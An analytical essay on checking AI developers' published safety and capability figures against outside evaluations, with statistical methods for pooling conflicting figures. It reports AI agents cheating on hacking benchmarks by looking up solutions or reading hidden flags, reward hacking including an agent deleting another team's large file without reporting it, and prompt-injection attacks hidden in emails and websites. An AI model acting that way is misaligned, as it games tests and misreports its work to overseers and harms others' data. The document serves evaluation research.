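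Averages can also hide a weakness within one tester's results. Emmerson and colleagues gave 18 models several versions of each test question and scored the answers for safety. When they counted only the worst answer to each question instead of the average, the models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Some of that drop is probably chance, since the lowest of several noisy scores will usually be below their average. Rerunning the worst versions would show how much of the weakness is real.

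Pooling can also give too much weight to benchmarks that overlap. Suppose a developer reports rates of 0.5% on each of four rewordings of one benchmark and 4.5% on an unrelated one. The plain average is 1.3%, but it rises to 2.5% if the four rewordings together count as one benchmark. An analyst who treats four copies of the same data as separate evidence will also calculate a standard error half as large as it should be.

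Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, reduce this double counting by giving benchmark $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j k(d_{ij})}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two benchmarks' descriptions, and $k$ is 1 for identical descriptions and close to 0 for very different ones. Four identical benchmarks with no close neighbours would each get a quarter of the weight of an isolated one. Lin and Lin tested the method on 148 benchmarks that developers had reported for 354 model configurations. When they added complete copies of some benchmarks, models moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking with equal weights, but by only 0.63 places with the new ones.

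The method can fail when developers report different benchmarks, and only 10.3% of the possible scores in this collection were available. If a model has a result for one of four related benchmarks, that group would get only a quarter of its intended weight. Lin and Lin solve this by calculating the weights separately for each model, using the benchmarks reported for it. Similar descriptions don't prove that two benchmarks repeat the same evidence, so an analyst with question-level results should check whether errors on the two are correlated before reducing their weight.

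## What have real comparisons found, and do they show misreporting?

Most published results for AI models have no figure from another party to compare them with. *Evaluation Cards*, which gathers scores from leaderboards, papers and company reports into one database, covered 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark in June 2026. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of them.

### How often published scores diverge

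*Evaluation Cards* flags two scores as divergent if they differ by more than 5% of the metric's range. It reports two rates of divergence that look contradictory. Of the roughly 900 pairs with several parties, 7.2% diverged. Of the 181 "metric groups", each holding scores from two or more organisations for one model on one metric, 94 (51.9%) diverged.

The different denominators probably explain the gap. About 65 of the 900 pairs diverged, which gives the 7.2%. But 181 metric groups can cover at most 181 pairs, so most of the 900 seem to have no metric that two organisations both scored, and could not have diverged. Without those pairs, the rate is at least 65 in 181, or 36%. The 7.2% therefore greatly understates how often comparable scores disagree.

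The 5% threshold ignores sampling error, so neither percentage measures conflict. Mistakes in matching names can also create false divergences. For example, the database gives Llama 3.2 scores of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may well have tested different models. The headline counts cover disagreements between any two organisations, including pairs like this one where neither built the model, and they don't show whether developers' scores tend to be higher.

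Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The standard error of a gap between two such scores is about 1.7 points, so the 14-point gap almost certainly reflects differences in how the organisations tested the model rather than chance.

It is usually impossible to find that difference from the published record. *Evaluation Cards* looked at 180 pairs for which the database had results from both the developer and an outsider. It checked whether each record included the basic settings needed for a rerun, such as the output limit and the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. On average, developers' records included 0.0% of these settings and outsiders' records included 16.6%. Developers may have disclosed somewhat more than this, since a system card may state settings that never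 reached the database. Across the whole database, 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the settings.

Safety benchmarks appear to be an exception to the shortage of outside testing. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of the database's results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out tasks over many steps. Yet iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that most public data on safety comes from developers' own testing. These findings could both be true, because the database draws heavily on public leaderboards, whereas many safety figures in system cards come from a company's private tests, which no outsider can add to a leaderboard.

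### What developers leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared how much developers and outsiders report, not whether their numbers match. It scored 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance between groups of people more broadly and rigorously.

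The selection of sources may have favoured the outside studies. The researchers included developers' blogs and press releases but mostly limited outside studies to peer-reviewed work, which is probably more thorough. They also left out joint evaluations with organisations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, because those covered other subjects, such as biological weapons. The study is therefore not evidence about how fully developers report on dangerous capabilities.

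Its interviews with developers suggest a reason for the gaps. Companies gave social-impact reporting low priority unless it helped them win customers or comply with rules. Only the developer has authoritative information on subjects such as energy use, the source of training data and content moderators' working conditions, so if it omits them, outsiders have nothing to compare.

### Tests by competitors and governments

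In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models so the tests could run.

The results did not consistently favour the company running the test. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were as well aligned as its own models or better, though it was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1's willingness to help with misuse. In OpenAI's test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined far less often and made more errors. The ranking on that test therefore depended on how a reader weighed refusals against wrong answers. The exchange produced few direct checks on published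 figures because each company used its own tests rather than repeating the other's.

A government institute that reran a developer's published safety test would provide a cleaner comparison, but examples are hard to find. Institutes tend to design their own tests, sometimes with the companies. NIST, the American standards agency, describes one such project, in which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute, several AI developers and the security company Gray Swan published a paper on a public hacking competition. Competitors tried to hijack AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in the emails, websites and code that the agents read. The results are useful evidence about the weaknesses of current models, but everyone worked from the same data, so the paper does not compare a company's figure with a government's.

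Government work on cheating is more directly relevant to a developer's claim. Cybench is a set of hacking challenges in which a model proves its success by finding hidden text called a flag. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported pass rates near 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 without auditing the runs for cheating. NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of the Cybench logs it examined, which would make such an audit seem unnecessary.

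Kouremetis, who works at the security company Dreadnode, then gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and had every run audited. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed in 210 of 506 runs (41.5%), but 78 of those passes involved cheating, and without them the pass rate was 26.1%. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the flag from the test system's own files. The strictest instruction against cheating reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though it increased cheating in four models.

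NIST's 0.3% cheating rate is a share of all logs, so the closer match in Kouremetis is the 33.0% of all runs that involved cheating. That is about 110 times NIST's figure, though the two audits may differ in their models, tasks and definitions of cheating. Kouremetis instead presents 37.1%, the share of passes that involved cheating, as the truth behind the earlier, lower estimates. Neither audit shows that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in Anthropic's runs. Anthropic's pass rate could be accurate and still overstate the model's hacking skill, and only the logs from those runs could show by how much.

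### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a more regular source of outside figures. It launched on 1 December 2026 with reports on 78 models, using 17 benchmarks. The company keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes the results harder for anyone else to check.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, or crosses a boundary, instead of doing the task properly. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

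| Model | Developer | Runs with reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The OpenAI and Google figures in the table, except the one for Gemini 3.8 Flash, are on Gray Swan's own page, and Fakti.bg reports the other three. Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a single scenario can move it by up to 4 points. The 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could come entirely from one scenario in which Claude cheated in about five out of six runs and Astra never did, so the order of the best models might change with a different set of scenarios. The gap between Astra and Grok 4.7 is much less likely to depend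 on the choice of scenarios, because it would require large differences in at least 13 of the 25.

These results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's own, because the models are different versions and the tests measure different behaviour. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and counted one kind of overreach, going beyond the authorised target. On its launch page, it reported rates of 0% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan used ordinary tasks and counted several kinds of cheating. The tracker's rates are 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The similar Astra rates therefore don't confirm OpenAI's figure, and the large gap between the Sol rates isn't evidence of a conflict.

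A shared label doesn't make two figures comparable either. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four developers on tasks that offered them shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, far below the tracker's highest rates. The benchmark tested different models from the tracker, and its shortcuts may have been less tempting or harder to find.

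Even within the tracker, failure rates cover different numbers of attempts. Its benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse give the chance that a safeguard fails in one attempt, which was 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that a model reads, iAfrica reports the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. That figure was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each attack had the same, independent chance of success, that chance would be only 17%. Nvidia could honestly publish 17% for the same model and attacks, and a reader who missed the difference in attempts would think the two figures seriously conflicted.

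The tracker is also only partly independent of the developers it ranks. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but the company developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia and has published research with several of the developers it ranks. The results show no obvious bias towards Nvidia, whose model did worst on prompt injection.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that evaluators' links to the industry can bias results even when no company interferes. He imagines an evaluator who receives a generous job offer from the company being tested and worries about losing both the job and future invitations if the report is critical. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1, the voluntary standard for outside evaluations, because its rules on employment do not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers.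 He also thinks the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access.

His argument is about incentives and does not show that any particular evaluation was wrong. But if outside evaluators tend to favour the developer, their agreement with its figures is weaker evidence than it seems. A result worse than the developer's is stronger evidence when the evaluator had something to lose by publishing it.

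### Two records of self-driving car accidents

A legal duty to report would not remove the problem, as an invented example about self-driving cars shows. Suppose a researcher compares accidents covered in the media with the collision reports that manufacturers must file. The researcher asks whether the two records indicate changes in risk in the same months, and measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

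$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of months in which the records agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the records agree in 62% of months and would agree in 60% by chance, kappa is only 0.05.

A researcher who treats the manufacturers' filings as the truth will count every disagreement as an error in the media data. The media data may be at fault, since journalists tend to cover dramatic accidents and ignore minor ones, and their interest in the subject rises and falls. But a manufacturer that failed to report some collisions would also lower the agreement, and the comparison could not show which source was wrong. A legal duty to report gives companies a reason to be accurate, but their filings are still not an independent measurement, and testing them would require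 police or insurance records.

### What a conflict proves

A conflict between a developer's figure and an outsider's has many possible causes, and false reporting is only one of them.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Chance | The gap disappears when both parties repeat their tests on new prompts |
| Different setup or model version | The gap disappears when one party adopts the other's setup or version |
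| Grader error | Careful human graders disagree with the automatic grades |
| Leaked test questions | The model does much better on the public questions than on new ones of the same kind |
| Selective publication | The logs contain less flattering runs that the developer did not publish |
| Clerical error | The published figure doesn't match the logs, and the developer's mistakes go in both directions |
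| Mistake or bias by the outsider | Other outsiders cannot reproduce the outsider's figure |
| Deliberate false reporting | The logs contradict the published figure, and internal records show that somebody knew |

How much a conflict should raise suspicion depends on how often honest figures disagree. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of developers' figures are false, that false figures diverge from outsiders' 90% of the time, and that honest ones do so 50% of the time, roughly the rate among the metric groups in *Evaluation Cards*. The probability that a divergent figure is false is then

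$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.5} = 3.5\%$$

which is hardly more than before. If the testers first match their setups and allow for sampling error, so that honest figures diverge only 5% of the time, the same calculation gives 27%. Even then, the figure is more likely to be honest than false. The 2% is a guess, but any low starting value leads to the same conclusion.

Many gaps in the same direction are more informative than one large gap, because clerical errors and sampling error should favour the developer only about half the time. If gaps actually favoured developers 70% of the time, a study would need about 50 independent comparisons to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it (80% power). No published set of matched safety figures seems to be that large.

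Even if a developer's scores differ from outsiders' in the direction that suits the developer, that doesn't prove dishonesty, because the developer may know better than anyone else how to get good performance from its model. Comparing ordinary benchmarks with dangerous-capability tests helps, because greater skill should raise a developer's scores on both. If a developer scored its models higher than outsiders did on the benchmarks it advertises, but lower on the tests that might force it to add safeguards, skill would not explain both differences, but self-interest would. The developer might have reported false results, or only put less effort into the unwelcome tests.

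Logs can distinguish between explanations that fit the same published figures. In the invented example with the rarer failures, the developer reported 10 violations in 2,000 prompts and evaluator A found 12 in 600. If the developer's log showed 40 violations for that run, the published figure would be false, though perhaps by mistake. If the log showed 10 violations in that run and about 40 in each of four unpublished runs, the figure would be accurate but misleading. A log with only one run and 10 violations would rule out both problems, provided nobody had removed anything from it.

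An outsider with access to the stored answers can check a random sample instead of reading them all. Suppose 30 of the 1,990 answers the developer counted as harmless were really violations, which would bring its total to 40 and its rate to 2.0%, the same as evaluator A's. An outsider who checked 200 of these answers would have a 96% chance of finding at least one violation. The sample must be random because a developer that chose the 200 answers could leave out the bad ones. Finding a violation would show that the developer's count was too low, but the grader might be at fault.

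An outsider can test the developer's figure directly by rerunning the developer's setup on new, randomly drawn prompts. On 1,000 prompts, a true rate of 0.5% would produce about 5 violations and a rate of 2.0% about 20. If the outsider took 10 or fewer violations as support for the lower rate and more than 10 as support for the higher one, they would be wrong only about 1% of the time, whichever rate was true. If the result supported the developer, the conflict would have to come from the evaluator's test or from a difference between the two setups. If it supported the evaluator, the developer's original result would need explaining, and selective publication would be one of the first things to check.

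None of the real comparisons above includes this kind of evidence of false reporting. But some show that published figures omit important information, and the cheating audit shows that an accurate pass rate can mislead.

### Accurate numbers, doubtful conclusions

The best evidence that developers' numbers are mostly accurate is Epoch AI's check of eight GPQA Diamond scores. Developers also publish unwelcome results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, which required stronger protections. A company determined to make its models look harmless would have avoided that finding. But it is limited evidence of honesty, because hacking skill is partly a selling point, and the same page advertises Astra as the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed.

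AI Lab Watch argues the opposite, but it disputes the companies' conclusions more than their numbers. It mainly objects that developers report low scores on dangerous-capability tests and conclude that a model is safe without showing that they tried hard enough to draw out its abilities. As the RE-Bench and ARC-AGI-3 cases showed, two very different scores for one model can each be accurate for the test that produced it.

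Safety conclusions tend to go further than the numbers behind them because, leaving aside cheating and grading errors, test results are closer to minimum estimates of the danger than maximum ones. A capability test shows what a model did with a certain amount of help, and someone with better tools may get more from it. An attack success rate covers only the attacks the testers thought of. To claim a model is safe, a developer needs a maximum, so it has to argue that nobody is likely to do much better than its testers did. That argument can be wrong even if every published number is correct.

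The two cases are compatible, and the evidence so far fits both better than it fits widespread falsification. But the evidence that the numbers are accurate comes mainly from public capability benchmarks, where a developer knows that anyone can repeat the test and expose a false score. Many harmful-answer rates come from private prompts and graders, so outsiders can't repeat those tests without the developer's help. A false figure could go unchallenged for as long as the developer refused to help.

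## What should be done with figures that conflict?

A company board, a regulator or a customer often has to act before anyone has explained why the figures conflict. In the invented example with the rarer failures, the developer found 10 violations in 2,000 prompts (0.5%), evaluator A found 12 in 600 (2.0%) and evaluator B found 9 in 500 (1.8%). Suppose again that the developer has promised not to release a model with a rate above 1.5%. Whether it may release this model depends on how the analyst treats the developer's own figure.

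| Treatment of the developer's figure | Pooled rate | 95% interval | Probability that the true rate is above 1.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full weight | 1.24% | 0.87–1.76% | 14% |
| Half weight | 1.48% | 1.01–2.16% | 47% |
| Bias term (standard deviation 1) | 1.81% | 1.19–2.73% | 81% |
| Left out | 1.91% | 1.25–2.91% | 87% |

Each probability assumes that the prior is flat and that the treatment in its row is right. The same data can therefore support releasing the model or holding it back, depending on the treatment, so an analyst needs to justify the choice of treatment without relying on the result.

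### Reporting separately or dropping a source

Reporting the figures side by side, with their sample sizes and test setups, requires no assumption about how they relate. The 95% intervals are 0.27–0.93% for the developer, 1.1–3.5% for A and 0.9–3.4% for B. Any pooled estimate should appear next to these. The board still has to decide whether to release the system. It could take the cautious option and act on the highest figure, but that rule penalises a developer for allowing more tests, because each extra test is another chance of a high result. If the true rate were 1.2% and five honest evaluators each ran 600 prompts, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one reported a rate above 1.5%.

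Dropping a source means assuming that it provides no useful information about the target quantity. That is reasonable if the source tested the wrong model version or its grader was broken. A large gap between its figure and the others is a poor reason by itself to drop it. Some analysts use a rule called test-then-pool, which includes a source only if it doesn't differ significantly from the rest. Suppose the rule drops the developer's figure if it is more than two standard errors from the evaluators' combined one. If the developer had found 20 violations, the rule would drop its figure and leave a rate of 1.91%, which is too high for release. If it had found one more, the rule would keep the figure and the pooled rate would be 1.42%, which is low enough for release.

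### Discounting with a power prior

A power prior uses the same device as power-scaling to reduce a source's weight, raising its likelihood to a power $a_0$ between 0 and 1. With $L_D$ as the developer's likelihood and $L_I$ as the evaluators', the posterior is

$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto p(\theta)\,L_I(\theta)\,L_D(\theta)^{a_0}$$

Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) explain in *From priors to performance* that a source with $n_0$ observations and weight $a_0$ counts as roughly $a_0 n_0$ observations. Giving the developer's test half weight makes it count as 5 violations in 1,000 prompts, which raises the pooled rate from 1.24% to 1.48%.

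A weight of one half has no basis in the data. The pooled rate passes 1.5% once the weight falls below 46%, so two analysts with almost the same opinion of the developer could reach opposite decisions. The usual precaution is to try several weights, which should include zero. In the medical case described earlier, Gu and colleagues gave the two published summaries weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The two populations looked comparable at every weight, and Gu and colleagues called this conclusion robust to the choice of weight. But the conclusion reverses when they leave the summaries out, so it must change somewhere between 0 and 0.25, a range they didn't test.

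Instead of picking the weight, an analyst can put a prior on it and estimate it from the data, using a normalized power prior. With a uniform prior, the developer's weight in the invented example averages about 0.21. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that this method discounts a source even when two estimates nearly coincide. For two figures with normal errors and a uniform prior, the average weight can't exceed 0.6 even if the figures agree perfectly. *ANPP* (2024) cites a proof that the weight converges to zero if there is any discrepancy between the datasets. With very large tests, a trivial difference in grading could therefore lead an analyst to discard a sound figure.

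### Modelling the bias

A power prior treats a doubtful source as imprecise. A bias term treats it as possibly wrong by some amount:

$$y_D = \theta + \beta + e_D, \qquad \beta \sim N(0, s^2)$$

Here $\beta$ is the developer's bias in log-odds and $e_D$ is its sampling error. Setting $s$ to 1 means that, before seeing the data, the analyst gives about a two-thirds chance that the bias changes the odds by a factor of less than 2.7 in either direction. If $m_I$ and $V_I$ are the evaluators' pooled log-odds and variance, and $v_D$ is the developer's variance, the estimated bias is

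$$\hat\beta = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + v_D + V_I}\,(y_D - m_I)$$

In the invented example, the log odds ratio is −1.18, with a 95% interval from −1.89 to −0.47, so the odds of a violation in the developer's figures are about 0.31 times those from independent evaluation. The pooled rate is 1.81%.

For a single test, a bias term with $s = 1$ gives the same pooled rate as a power prior with a weight of 9%. The two methods differ if the developer runs more prompts. In the earlier case of 100 violations in 20,000 prompts, a power prior with half weight would give a pooled rate of 0.74%, and the bias term would give 1.80%. The bias term is therefore better when the worry is a systematic fault.

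The prior on the bias largely decides the answer, however.

| Prior standard deviation of the bias | Estimated bias | Pooled rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.24% |
| 0.25 | −0.40 | 1.41% |
| 0.5 | −0.85 | 1.63% |
| 1 | −1.18 | 1.81% |
| 2 | −1.31 | 1.88% |
| No limit | −1.36 | 1.91% |

The pooled rate also depends on which source is given the bias term. If an analyst trusts the developer and thinks that A and B share a bias with a standard deviation of 1, the pooled rate is 0.56%. Both models predict the gap between the two sides equally well, so the analyst can't use the data to choose between them.

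A collection of matched figures for many AI models could supply a better prior. *Label-invariant models for the analysis of meta-epidemiological data* (2017) examines how flaws in medical trials affect their results. To estimate how much the bias varies, it uses only sets of trials that include at least two with the flaw and two without. The invented example has one developer and two evaluators, so it would not meet this requirement.

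Until someone compiles one, an analyst can report a range. In *A robust Bayesian bias-adjusted random effects model*, Raices Cruz, Troffaes and colleagues (2022) use a bounded set of priors for bias instead of a single prior, and calculate the result across the whole set. In the invented example, standard deviations from 0.5 to 2 give pooled rates from 1.63% to 1.88%. These are all above 1.5%, so the decision is the same across the range. If the standard deviations started at 0.25, the pooled rates would fall on both sides of 1.5%.

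The prior can also express the direction of the bias. *Synthesizing cross-design evidence and cross-format data using network meta-regression* (2022) suggests assigning a probability to the direction when it is uncertain. For a developer with an interest in a low rate, it is simpler to centre the prior below zero. A mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would raise the pooled rate from 1.63% to 1.73%.

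### Robust priors and learned weights

A robust mixture prior allows for two possibilities, that the developer's figure is relevant and that it isn't. The prior for the evaluators' rate is

$$\gamma\,\pi_D(\theta) + (1-\gamma)\,\pi_V(\theta)$$

where $\pi_D$ comes from the developer's data, $\pi_V$ is vague and $\gamma$ is the weight on the developer's part. According to *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023), the vague part gives the prior heavier tails, which makes the result more robust when the data contradict it. After the evaluators report, the weight becomes

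$$\tilde\gamma = \frac{\gamma Z_D}{\gamma Z_D + (1-\gamma) Z_V}$$

where $Z_D$ and $Z_V$ are the probability densities that the two parts gave to the evaluators' data. In the invented example, let $\gamma$ be 0.5 and let the vague part be the normal prior used earlier, with mean −4 and standard deviation 1.5. The developer's weight falls to 0.8%, and the estimated rate is about 1.9%. If the evaluators had also found a rate of 0.5%, the weight would have risen to about 80%.

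If the vague part is too wide, the developer's figure keeps too much weight. With a standard deviation of 1,000, the vague part would spread its probability so thinly over absurd rates that the developer's figure would predict the evaluators' data better, despite the conflict, and the developer's weight would rise to 85%. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) attributes this effect, a form of Lindley's paradox, to fixing the prior weight without regard to the width of the vague part. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) finds that a vague part adapts faster to bias when it carries as much information as a single observation. Here, that would mean a standard deviation of about 7 and a developer's weight of 4%.

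Other methods estimate a weight for every source. In *Trust-aware multimodal data fusion for yield estimation*, Patel, Krofcheck and colleagues (2025) combined seismic records, crater measurements, radar images and street photographs to estimate the size of the 2020 explosion in Beirut. Each kind of data had its own power, as in a power prior, and the powers added up to one. The method estimates the powers from the data, giving less weight to sources that disagree with the model. They estimated 0.34–0.48 kilotons, while estimates in earlier studies ranged from 0.2 to 1.4. But nobody knows the true size, so the narrower range doesn't show that the weights were right.

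*TRACE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) weights sources by comparing them with a trusted dataset. The trusted data come from the population of interest, and the sources are other studies' estimates of the same regression coefficients. The method chooses weights, adding up to one, so that the combined estimates match the trusted data, and determines separately for each coefficient whether to use the combination. In a test on gene activity in six brain tissues, it predicted slightly better in five of them than an analysis without the other tissues, although a competing method that used the original records did best in five.

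With one violation rate per source, these weights would be meaningless, because many combinations of 0.5%, 2.0% and 1.8% produce the same average. The method needs many coefficients, most of them compatible with the combined sources. Results for dozens of categories of harmful request might be enough, but *TRACE* handles only linear regression with normal errors, and it ignores both the uncertainty in the sources' estimates and any dependence between them. A source can also receive a high weight without being accurate. In one simulation, the ideal combination gave half the weight to a source whose effects were three times too large for some variables, because the other sources' errors offset that source's errors.

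A more serious problem is that methods that learn weights from agreement among the sources tend to discount whichever source is outnumbered. Suppose the developer's contractor from the earlier example had tested the model instead of evaluator B. Evaluator A's figure would then be 3.8 standard errors from the other two, and an automatic method would discount it. If the developer and the contractor had both tested a version that refused more often than the one on sale, the method would have discounted the only accurate figure. A developer could even cause this deliberately by commissioning more tests with the same fault. Grouping related sources, as before, would help, but analysts should discount a figure because of what they find in the test setups or logs, not because it is outnumbered.

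### How large a bias would change the decision?

A tipping-point analysis avoids choosing a prior for the bias. As in the medical example, it finds how far one source's data would have to shift to reverse a decision. At full weight, the pooled log-odds in the invented example are −4.38, the 1.5% threshold is −4.18, and the developer has a weight of 0.326. The tipping point is

$$\frac{-4.18 - (-4.38)}{0.326} \approx 0.60$$

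If the developer's log-odds are too low by more than 0.60, the pooled rate is above the threshold. The developer's true rate would then be at least 0.91% instead of 0.5%. A stricter safeguard setting that blocked 45% of the violations during the developer's test would be enough. (If the developer had instead miscounted, it would take 25 violations to cross the threshold, because a higher count would also make its figure more precise and increase its weight.)

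A bias of that size is plausible here, because the estimated bias is −1.18, nearly twice the tipping point. A decision to release the model would therefore be fragile. A decision to hold it back would also be fragile, because without the developer's figure, the rate would fall below 1.5% if the evaluators' shared method overstated the odds by just 28%.

Zou and Ding (2026), in *Bias-aware meta-analysis*, extend this approach to biases in every source at once. They assume only that no bias exceeds a limit, and they report two values of that limit. One is the smallest that makes the figures compatible with each other, and the other is the largest at which the conclusion remains statistically significant. They measure the limit $b$ in units of $\sqrt{J}\,\sigma$, where $J$ is the number of sources and $\sigma$ is the standard error of the precision-weighted mean. The confidence interval is that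 mean plus or minus

$$\sigma \times L(\sqrt{J}\,b)$$

where $L(x)$ is the 95th percentile of the absolute value of a normal variable with mean $x$ and variance 1. With no bias, $L$ is the familiar 1.96.

In Zou and Ding's reanalysis of eight trials of psychedelic-assisted therapy for depression, the results were compatible with one another at a bias limit of 0.27, and the benefit remained significant up to a limit of 5.7. In the invented example, the three figures are compatible only if at least one is off by about 0.31 in log-odds, and allowing for biases of that size widens the interval to 0.68–2.25%. Even with no bias, the interval includes the 1.5% threshold, so no limit both makes the figures compatible and keeps the whole interval below the threshold. Zou and Ding call this a null result. The three tests don't establish that the rate is below the threshold, although the pooled estimate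 of 1.24% is.

### Rerunning the test

When neither decision is robust, collecting new data helps more than reweighting the old data. Suppose a neutral body runs 3,000 new prompts from the same pool with the developer's setup and finds 54 violations (1.8%). Combining this result with the evaluators' figures gives 1.57% with the developer's original figure at full weight, 1.69% with it at half weight, 1.80% with the bias term and 1.83% with the original figure left out. All four estimates are above 1.5%, so the choice of discount no longer affects the decision. If the rerun instead found 15 violations (0.5%), the four estimates would range from 0.92% to 1.09%. The developer would then have a much stronger case for release, but someone would still have to explain the evaluators' results by changing one element of the setup at a time.

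The order of the checks affects how soon they resolve the conflict. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose ranking doubts about a safety argument by how likely each is to be justified, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. When figures conflict, regrading the stored answers will often rank first.

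Small doubts accumulate quickly. To be 95% confident in an argument that needs seven independent components to hold, a reader must be 99.3% confident in each. The earlier comparison of test setups had nine elements. If a reader were 99% sure that each one matched, and the doubts were independent, the chance that all nine matched would be only 91%.

### An agreement fixed in advance

Once a conflict appears, the developer and the evaluator each have a reason to prefer the explanation that suits them. They can avoid much of this bias by agreeing how to compare their figures before either has seen a result. There seems to be no standard protocol for this, but the methods above suggest what one should contain.

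| Item | A possible agreement in the invented example |
| --- | --- |
| Target quantity | The share of prompts in a named pool that draw a violation from the release version, with safeguards on, one attempt and a named grader |
| Margin of agreement | 0.5 percentage points in either direction |
| Sample size | 10,000 new prompts for each party, or a smaller set that both use |
| Rule for reruns | If the 90% interval for the gap is not entirely within the margin, the parties exchange and regrade their answers, and a neutral body then repeats the developer's setup on new prompts |
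| Publication | Both parties send their counts to a third party, which publishes them together whatever they show |

The margin should reflect the decision. With a release threshold of 1.5%, a margin of 2 points would let the parties "agree" on rates of 0.5% and 2.0%. The sample size follows from the margin. For an expected rate $p$, a margin $m$ and an 80% chance of confirming agreement when the true rates are equal, each party needs about

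$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{m^2}$$

prompts. (The 1.282 replaces the 0.842 in Singh's formula because the gap must pass a test in each direction.) A rate of 1.5% and a margin of 0.5 points give about 10,000. If both parties ran the same prompts and their results disagreed on 0.5% of them, roughly 1,700 would do.

Simultaneous publication prevents either party from adjusting its test after seeing the other's result. It also prevents selective reporting by either side.

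The protocol should also specify what happens if the figures still conflict after the rerun, or if the release date comes before the rerun is finished. The parties could agree to base the decision on the neutral body's figure alone, or to apply a discount they have already chosen. Clinical trials offer a precedent. *From priors to performance* notes that researchers can fully specify some priors based on earlier data before they see the new results, which is useful when they submit an analysis to a regulator.

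### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Cost is the most practical objection. A large developer can afford to run ten thousand short prompts with an automatic grader, but tests that need expert human graders, or in which an agent works for hours on each task, cost much more. For those tests, the parties may have to accept a wider margin and say so. They can save money by sharing prompts and reserving full reruns for results near a decision threshold, since a conflict between 0.01% and 0.03% wouldn't change whether a system meets a 1.5% limit.

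Developers may also object that dangerous prompts, unreleased models and details of safeguards must stay secret. Most of the calculations here need only counts, which reveal little. Finding the cause of a conflict requires the prompts and answers, but the parties can give these to a body that both trust. To prove that nobody changed the prompts afterwards, they can publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding the sample size, the scoring rule or the number of runs. Barrett and colleagues point out that outsiders struggle to trust developers' judgements they can't reproduce, and recommend including external challengers whose explicit aim is to find flaws.

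Developers can also game a known rule. Under the two-standard-error rule, a developer that had found 40 violations would do better to report 21 than 10, because the smaller understatement would keep its figure in the pool. A developer could also train its model on the agreed kind of prompt. It is still better to publish the rule, so that others can check that the parties followed it, but to keep the prompts private until the test. The rule should also avoid cut-offs at which a small change in one figure has a large effect. It would also help if a neutral body reran some of a developer's tests, chosen at random. If it reran one in five, a developer that falsified five results would have only a 33% chance that none of them would be rerun.
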